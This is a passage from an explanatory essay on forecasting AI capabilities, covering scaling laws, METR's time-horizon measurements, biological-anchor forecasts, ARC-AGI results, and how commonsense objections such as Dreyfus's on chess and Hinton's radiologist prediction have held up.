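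The team used their results to criticise an existing model. Gopher, built by their own company, DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Their analysis implied that a smaller model with more text would do better for the same computation, so they built one called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With their fitted constants (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), Chinchilla's predicted loss is

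1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92

compared with 1.97 for Gopher. A loss of 1.92 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 15%, taking a geometric average, where a perfect predictor would manage 18%. Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the equation. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed constants worse. Their estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97.

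The two predictions differ by only 0.05, but they imply different amounts of room for improvement. Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 above the floor under the original constants and 0.16 above it under the new ones, so the original constants imply nearly 50% more room. In both versions, ten times more computation, divided evenly between model size and training text, removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

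The main assumption is that the curve continues beyond the models used to fit it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier scaling law in 2020 and recommended spending extra computation mostly on larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) examines how details of training and accounting, such as a long warm-up period and leaving out the computation in a model's final layer, contributed to the disagreement. Meanwhile, several companies had trained very large models on too little text.

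The equation also describes only one way of training, and its constants change when researchers find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, which would be a factor of 36 after two years. A forecaster therefore has to project improvements in methods as well as spending, and the scaling law doesn't predict those improvements.

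### From prediction error to test scores

Few people outside AI companies care about a model's loss. The scaling-law equation predicts a loss for Chinchilla that is 0.03 to 0.05 lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants used. Chinchilla also scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a gain that a forecaster could not have predicted from the equation.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, versions of GPT-3 could hardly do short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear without warning, a smooth fall in loss is little help in predicting them.

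Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the marker gives credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%, so steady improvement on each digit produces a jump in the score. When the researchers gave partial credit, most of the jumps disappeared.

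This explains the leaps but doesn't make scores easy to forecast. Someone who uses a model to do a sum needs all five digits to be right. But a forecaster who knows how often smaller models get each digit right can project that rate for a larger model and calculate the score from it. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

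Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that these scores depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers offered, which changes irregularly as models grow. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed earlier experiments and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues reported that a simple equation fitted scores on several popular benchmarks well, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

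These findings conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, while Lourie and colleagues found that small changes to an experiment could change the whole pattern. A company can predict the performance of its next large model fairly well if it has a series of small models trained in the same way. Outsiders seldom have such a series, and will usually predict better by projecting an index that combines several benchmarks, because a sudden jump in one then matters less.

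### How METR measures a time horizon

Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, an employer wouldn't know what work the system could do. METR's time horizon is meant to close that gap by measuring tasks in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing an error in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

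METR timed software, machine-learning and security professionals with about five years' experience on average, in over 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, although researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

chance of success = S(β × (log h − log t))

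Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and S is the S-shaped curve that the capability index also uses. The slope β, which is unrelated to the β in the scaling law, measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

The horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If a system's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it should succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. The same curve reaches 99% for tasks of about 35 seconds, though METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence.

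A model can reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine, as the experiments on human projection would suggest.

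### How fast are horizons growing?

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues' best-fitting trend doubles every 207 days, or about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised some tasks and added others, bringing the total to 228. The trend then depended heavily on where the line started:

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
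|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend line also depended on the tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models had not changed. Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions.

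Choosing the wrong starting year for a trend can quickly make a forecast wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a member of METR's staff in early 2026, describes how the slower trend implied that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to just under 20 by the end of the year. Within weeks the writer's forecasts looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

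Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. He analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth in time horizon from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the later doublings, which took place above 30 minutes.

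By 2026 the test was too easy to measure the best models reliably. Estimating the task length at which a system fails half the time requires enough tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval around the model's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and since May the tracking page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

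That November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

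### Do the test tasks resemble real work?

METR chose tasks that a computer can score, and real work is often harder to score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the results almost meaningless as a guide to automation. The tasks don't involve other people, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks the sample of human professionals is too small and unrepresentative.

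Kwa and colleagues had already looked for some of these problems. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. They also tested AI on a few maintenance jobs from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. On that evidence, a 16-hour horizon would be about one to three hours' work for someone who knows the project.

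More recent evidence suggests the gap may be widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, and found much shorter horizons on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would imply.

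METR has also tried measuring useful work in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of effort on each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget above which people would have achieved more for the same money. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

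A forecast depends on whether AI's performance on real work lags behind its performance on tests by a fixed factor or falls further behind each year. If horizons on real work are always a tenth as long, AI reaches any given task length 3.3 doublings later than on the tests. That delay stays constant, at 13 months for a four-month doubling time or 23 months for a seven-month one. If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, the delay keeps increasing, and a forecaster needs a separate trend for real work. Kwa and colleagues' results support the fixed factor. Naam's support the widening gap, but his comparison of growth rates covers only a few months at one company.

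### How long is long enough?

Suppose a system has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's older suite could measure reliably. The time it takes to reach a longer horizon is

doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ 16 hours)

Going from about 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The table uses two doubling times, one close to recent estimates and one close to the trend since 2019.

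| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 34 months | 60 months |

Raising the requirement from a month to three years delays the forecast by about 21 months at the faster rate and 36 at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability, at which horizons are a fifth as long, would add another 9 or 16 months.

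The data can help a forecaster choose between the columns, but not between the rows. Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons, both of them beliefs about human work. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a system better than most experts given a month to work could write large applications, start companies and make scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might pick up the background to a job as a person does.

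Longer thresholds raise the question of whether multi-year tasks exist at all. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them. A doctoral thesis takes three years or more, but most of it consists of experiments and chapters that take weeks. A one-month horizon may be enough for a thesis if a system can do each of these and keep good notes, but it is too short if a good thesis depends mainly on slowly learning which experiments are worth doing. A professor who has supervised twenty students may judge how much that slow learning matters better than an engineer who knows the scaling laws.

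The horizons also come almost entirely from tasks in software, machine learning and security. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that readers were wrong to take METR's result to mean AGI within five years, because the result showed little about AGI. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a system's horizon were 100 times shorter in another field, that field would be 6.6 doublings, or between two and four years, behind.

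### Using the brain as the yardstick

Before anyone measured time horizons, the best-known bridge to a date for advanced AI was the computation performed by the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when it would be possible to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about

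10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

This was one of her six "biological anchors". Another was the computation in all of animal evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which assumed a neural network that used about as much computation as a brain and applied scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. She then projected when somebody could afford that training, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050.

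The bridging assumption is that a network comparable to the brain, trained for long enough with known methods, would be transformative. The forecast depends heavily on how long that training must be. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, close to the lowest anchor, and Chinchilla was not transformative. Cotra had given that anchor only a small weight.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Moravec had used a similar comparison of computing power in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

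The analogy with watts is a little unfair, because scaling laws relate computation to a model's performance, measured as loss, and nothing similar relates electrical power to performance. But the claim that a certain loss or network size amounts to human ability needs separate support, and Yudkowsky was right that biology doesn't provide it.

The weakest number in Cotra's forecast turned out to be the rate at which algorithms improve, which has nothing to do with biology. In a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, the reviewer concluded that underestimating this rate was her main mistake and that most of the rest was about right. She had assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years, a three- to sixfold saving over five years. At Epoch AI's rate of six times a year, the saving would be about 7,800-fold. The two figures don't measure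 exactly the same thing, but the difference is large enough to move a forecast by decades.

One commenter suspected that social pressure had decided Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a faster rate, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The reviewer replied that she had little freedom to choose the rate, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that even rounding its result up would have left the forecast far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra had later shortened her timeline by changing about five other assumptions, so she had plenty of freedom elsewhere. The exchange can't settle her motives, but it does show that a careful model with this many adjustable parts could have produced a much earlier date without any obvious error.

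### Lowering the bar from three years to one

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses time horizons instead. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

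A threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he now uses. It probably saves less time in the group's model, which allows doublings to get faster. The rest of the change came from new data and his shorter estimate of the doubling time, which was previously 5.5 months. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update doesn't mention any change to Lifland's threshold.

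Lowering the bar can be reasonable. If a system with a horizon of hours already does work that a forecaster thought would need a horizon of weeks, the forecaster set the bar too high. But lowering it risks counting the same evidence twice, since Opus 4.6's measured horizon had already made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo also had to infer from what the system did well how it would perform in place of a whole department, and this kind of inference is less reliable for machines than for people.

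Another choice in the model, whether each doubling is easier than the last, matters far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the parameter for this, one of the model's 33, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, since it could do any task a person could, however long. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, so anyone who accepts that view has to let growth speed up at some point, which this parameter allows. The evidence for when it speeds up would have to come from very long tasks, where measurement is poorest.

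### What does knowing how AI is built add?

Technical knowledge can explain why language models make strange spelling mistakes. The models receive text as tokens, many of them whole words, rather than letter by letter. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compares these mistakes to an optical illusion that fools nearly everyone but hardly affects their lives. Someone who knows about tokens won't apply the ability model and conclude from a miscounted letter that a chatbot is bad at mathematics.

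Predicting the next improvement is harder, as reasoning models show. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Lee gives its time horizon as 40 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4. Its successor, o3, was significantly above the long-run trend. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law could not have predicted this, because it has no term for reinforcement learning or for time spent thinking.

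Some people who knew the methods did expect these gains. By 2022, researchers had shown that models did better when they wrote out their steps. In June 2024, three months before OpenAI previewed o1, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that models would improve a great deal by learning to think for longer. So technical knowledge helped people predict where gains would come from, but it didn't give them a reliable estimate of the size. A single correct forecast is also easy to overrate, because researchers propose many improvements that turn out to have little effect.

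The same kind of knowledge has suggested that the fast trend won't last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computation. A company that spends 1% of its computation on reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold by raising the share to half. After that, it can at most double that share without buying more chips.

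By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not shown up clearly. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes an 11-week METR investigation, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The finding covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for the 80% figure. If METR is right, the slowdown may be happening while AI's help with research more than makes up for it, and forecasters can't separate these two effects using the overall trend.

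Knowing how reasoning models learn is more useful for predicting which work they will do first. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check a program or a numerical answer in seconds, and gains have been greatest in mathematics and coding. It may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one, and models were weak at that sort of judgement in METR's latest tests. Forecasts about a particular job should therefore consider how quickly and cheaply someone can tell whether it has been done well.

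## Which commonsense objections to AI forecasts have held up?

Many people who doubt AGI forecasts don't dispute the trend lines but object that they leave out something obvious to anyone who has worked with competent people. Most of their objections take one of three forms: AI can't do what a child can, it doesn't learn as people do, or doing tasks isn't the same as doing a job. Versions of these objections go back to the 1960s, so there is now a record to check them against.

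### The case for common sense

Most adults have spent decades watching other people become good at things. They have seen new colleagues need more help than they give for the first month and then become indispensable. They have also seen colleagues who can recite every rule but freeze when a customer does something unexpected. AI developers know far more than most people about how a model works, but not about what a nurse or a bookkeeper does all day.

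Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, argues from what people ordinarily mean by a skill. When we say that a professional can play the strategy game StarCraft II, we mean that he could adapt to an opponent who tries something nobody has seen before, though it might take him five games. A benchmark never changes, so a system can score well on it without being able to adapt.

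Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues from his experience employing podcast editors. He spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, language-only tasks. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what his audience liked and got better.

This kind of knowledge is about how people do a job, and a machine may do it differently. Still, people who raise these objections can often name what a test leaves out, and some have predicted the consequences.

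### Dreyfus on chess

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, replied in a 1965 report that one of the celebrated chess programs had recently lost to a ten-year-old novice. He argued that good players see at a glance which part of the board matters instead of working through thousands of possible moves, and he doubted that clever search on faster machines could make up for lacking that ability.

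Two years later Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program. The mathematician Seymour Papert replied to him at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" with a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus's defenders say that he was describing the programs of his day and never claimed that computers would always play chess badly. Even so, Deep Blue won mainly by the method he doubted. Simon and Newell's forecast was also wrong, by 29 years. Someone who sided with Dreyfus in 1965 would have had the better forecast for the next decade or two and a worse one after that.

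Hubert Dreyfus also objected to treating early success as progress towards general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake and compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. Chess supports his objection. Programs mastered the game, but the one that beat Kasparov could only play chess.

Scaling laws and capability trends cover many generations of models, so today's forecasters are extrapolating from more than a first step. They can still commit the first-step fallacy when they choose an assumption that links a trend to AGI.

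*Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* reports that in 1965 Dreyfus also advised researchers that they could do nothing "directly" to create humanlike intelligence, and should aim for a partnership in which computers processed discrete symbols, which they do best. That fairly describes most useful software of the next half-century. By 1992, in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he considered the debate over and called his book "a view of a bygone period of history".

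The research he had criticised relied mostly on rules programmers wrote by hand. Modern language models learn from examples, so their success doesn't refute what he said about rules. It does count against anyone who took him to be predicting what no machine would ever do.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

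In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025, on which leading models scored below 5%. By December 2025, the best had passed 50%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game, though not necessarily every person solved them all.

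The scores since then depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize uses two:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

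OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels in OpenAI's own harness.

When Astra came out in September, many news reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledges having made the same comparison and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, Astra's score in that harness at maximum reasoning effort. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its Standard score.

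The Standard score is the right one for measuring progress from one model to the next, but the choice is less clear when comparing models with people. A human player remembers her train of thought between moves, so the adapter arguably puts the model in a more similar position. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes.

Before launch, ARC Prize's researchers also made a more specific prediction, that even an AI that solved a game would need to explore much more than a person. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figure is probably a demanding standard, because it is the median for people who completed the level and leaves out anyone who got stuck.

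The objection that AI fails at puzzles ordinary people can solve was correct each time a new version of ARC-AGI appeared. It stayed correct for about five years with the first version and about six months with the third. ARC Prize said in advance that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, and still says so, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of life doesn't. It aims to keep finding tasks that people can do and AI can't. This broader objection will hold until nobody can design such a test, and for physical work such as tidying a house, hardly any special test is needed yet to show it.

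### Does AI learn too slowly?

Bouchard's example of slow learning is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of StarCraft II. It first learned by imitating many human games, then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which comes to 23 years of play. By these figures, the human learned about 2,600 times faster. Some top players also thought that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because its regular opponents had learned how to beat it, while it couldn't learn from them.

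Bouchard bases an unusually confident forecast on this. Developers can't supply thousands of times more data, because that much data doesn't exist for many skills. There are very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example. In November 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and soon afterwards lowered the estimate to under 1 in 5,000, even with the period extended to the end of 2034.

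The predicted dates are years away, but some of the supporting claims can already be tested. Bouchard asked why language models, with perhaps a billion users, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s.

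Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also complicate the comparison with AlphaStar. AlphaStar's 60,000 years were training, whereas Astra learned each new game while playing it, in fewer moves than most people. A system can evidently be very slow to train and then quick to learn something new. But Astra's training may have included a lot of practice on similar games, and a short puzzle with fixed rules requires much less adaptation than playing a rival who changes strategy every week.

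### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel's objection is about what happens after training, when written instructions are roughly all that an ordinary user can give a language model. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No set of notes would be good enough to let that student play Charlie Parker.

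Models improve within a conversation. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were poor for the first few paragraphs and became useful after he rewrote some of them. The model lost all of that improvement when the session ended. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more training data for each job.

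He expected the objection to stop applying quite soon, and he attached dates to his view, which makes it easier to test than most objections. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. His date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the gap between how people and AI learn on the job is one of degree. People mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, he argued, and reinforcement learning can do the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. He also thought that other weaknesses, such as getting confused partway through, were holding AI back on most useful tasks. Another commenter, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario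 *AI 2027*, expected the problem to be solved by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be speeding up the research.

*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Patel's observation that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

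The dilemma leaves out a middle case. Suppose it costs $5 million to train a model in a skill that an employee picks up in a month. If the skill is using Excel and the model has a million users, that is $5 per user, which is clearly worth paying. Nobody would spend $5 million to teach a model one podcast's preferred style for clips. So even without learning on the job, AI could automate much of the work that is common to many workplaces, while still failing at the work that is particular to each one.

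Researchers are working on lasting learning. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages what a network has already learned. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without access to the text, rose from about a third to 47%. But as it trained on more passages in sequence, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. The same year, Google researchers proposed a design in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly, so that new learning overwrites less.

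Companies have also improved what a model retains during a long task, as the ARC-AGI-3 adapter does. Patel complained in 2025 that compressed histories lost hard-won details. Astra's near-perfect score suggests that this matters less now, at least for puzzles, but better retention within a task doesn't give the model six months' experience of one employer. In his December essay, Patel predicted that companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that matching people might take another five to ten years.

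### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though The New Republic quotes him adding that it might be ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody on the stage objected and that he found the argument compelling.

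Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the first, but the second also depended on what radiologists do. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and two colleagues listed five jobs that people would still have to do with medical images, including choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the machine. They made this commonsense objection before the outcome was known, although they had studied the profession first.

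The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and that they are in short supply. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds that he now thinks he was right about the direction but wrong about the speed.

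Many writers say AI hasn't replaced radiologists because reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching.

That can't be the whole explanation. If AI had taken over all the reading, hospitals could have done the same work with 64% as many radiologists. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would bring the requirement back up to

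0.64 × 1.25 = 80%

of the original number. The profession should have shrunk by a fifth, and it grew. A reader of Mousa's article also objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so for them the reduction should have been even larger.

AI has not taken over the reading of medical scans. Mousa describes more than 700 approved products, most of which check one type of image for one condition. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis made by software alone.

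An earlier case in radiology showed that test results can mislead. American regulators approved software for spotting breast cancer in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 it was helping to read about 74% of mammograms. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancers.

The objection was right about jobs, but radiology is a weaker test of it than people usually assume, because the law protects radiologists from replacement in a way that it doesn't protect programmers or translators. Gans considers the profession informative because it looked so exposed to AI, but the legal protection makes it less useful for forecasting what will happen to other jobs.

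### When software developers misjudged their own speed

Programmers have much less legal protection, and AI is better at their work than at almost anyone else's. In early 2025, METR ran a trial of AI tools with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

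| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 38% shorter |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included that the developers knew their own projects very well and that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up, as one would expect from Patel's argument.

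The trial supports the objection that test scores overstate how much AI helps with real work. But it counts against the broader case for common sense, because the developers were wrong despite their long experience of the job. The economists and machine-learning experts did even worse, so technical knowledge didn't prevent errors either.

The slowdown probably didn't last. In February 2026 METR published results from a second trial, which began the previous August with newer tools and 57 developers. With AI, developers from the original study took 18% less time on tasks, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect, or even slowed developers slightly.

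METR thinks these figures are too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The researchers now think a speed-up is likely but can't say how large it is.

In a survey that METR published that May, people in technical work gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, and said it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Nobody knows whether respondents exaggerated as much as the developers did in 2025, but if they did, by a factor of 119 ÷ 80, or about 1.5, the real speed-up would be about twofold.

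### More code, fewer finished products

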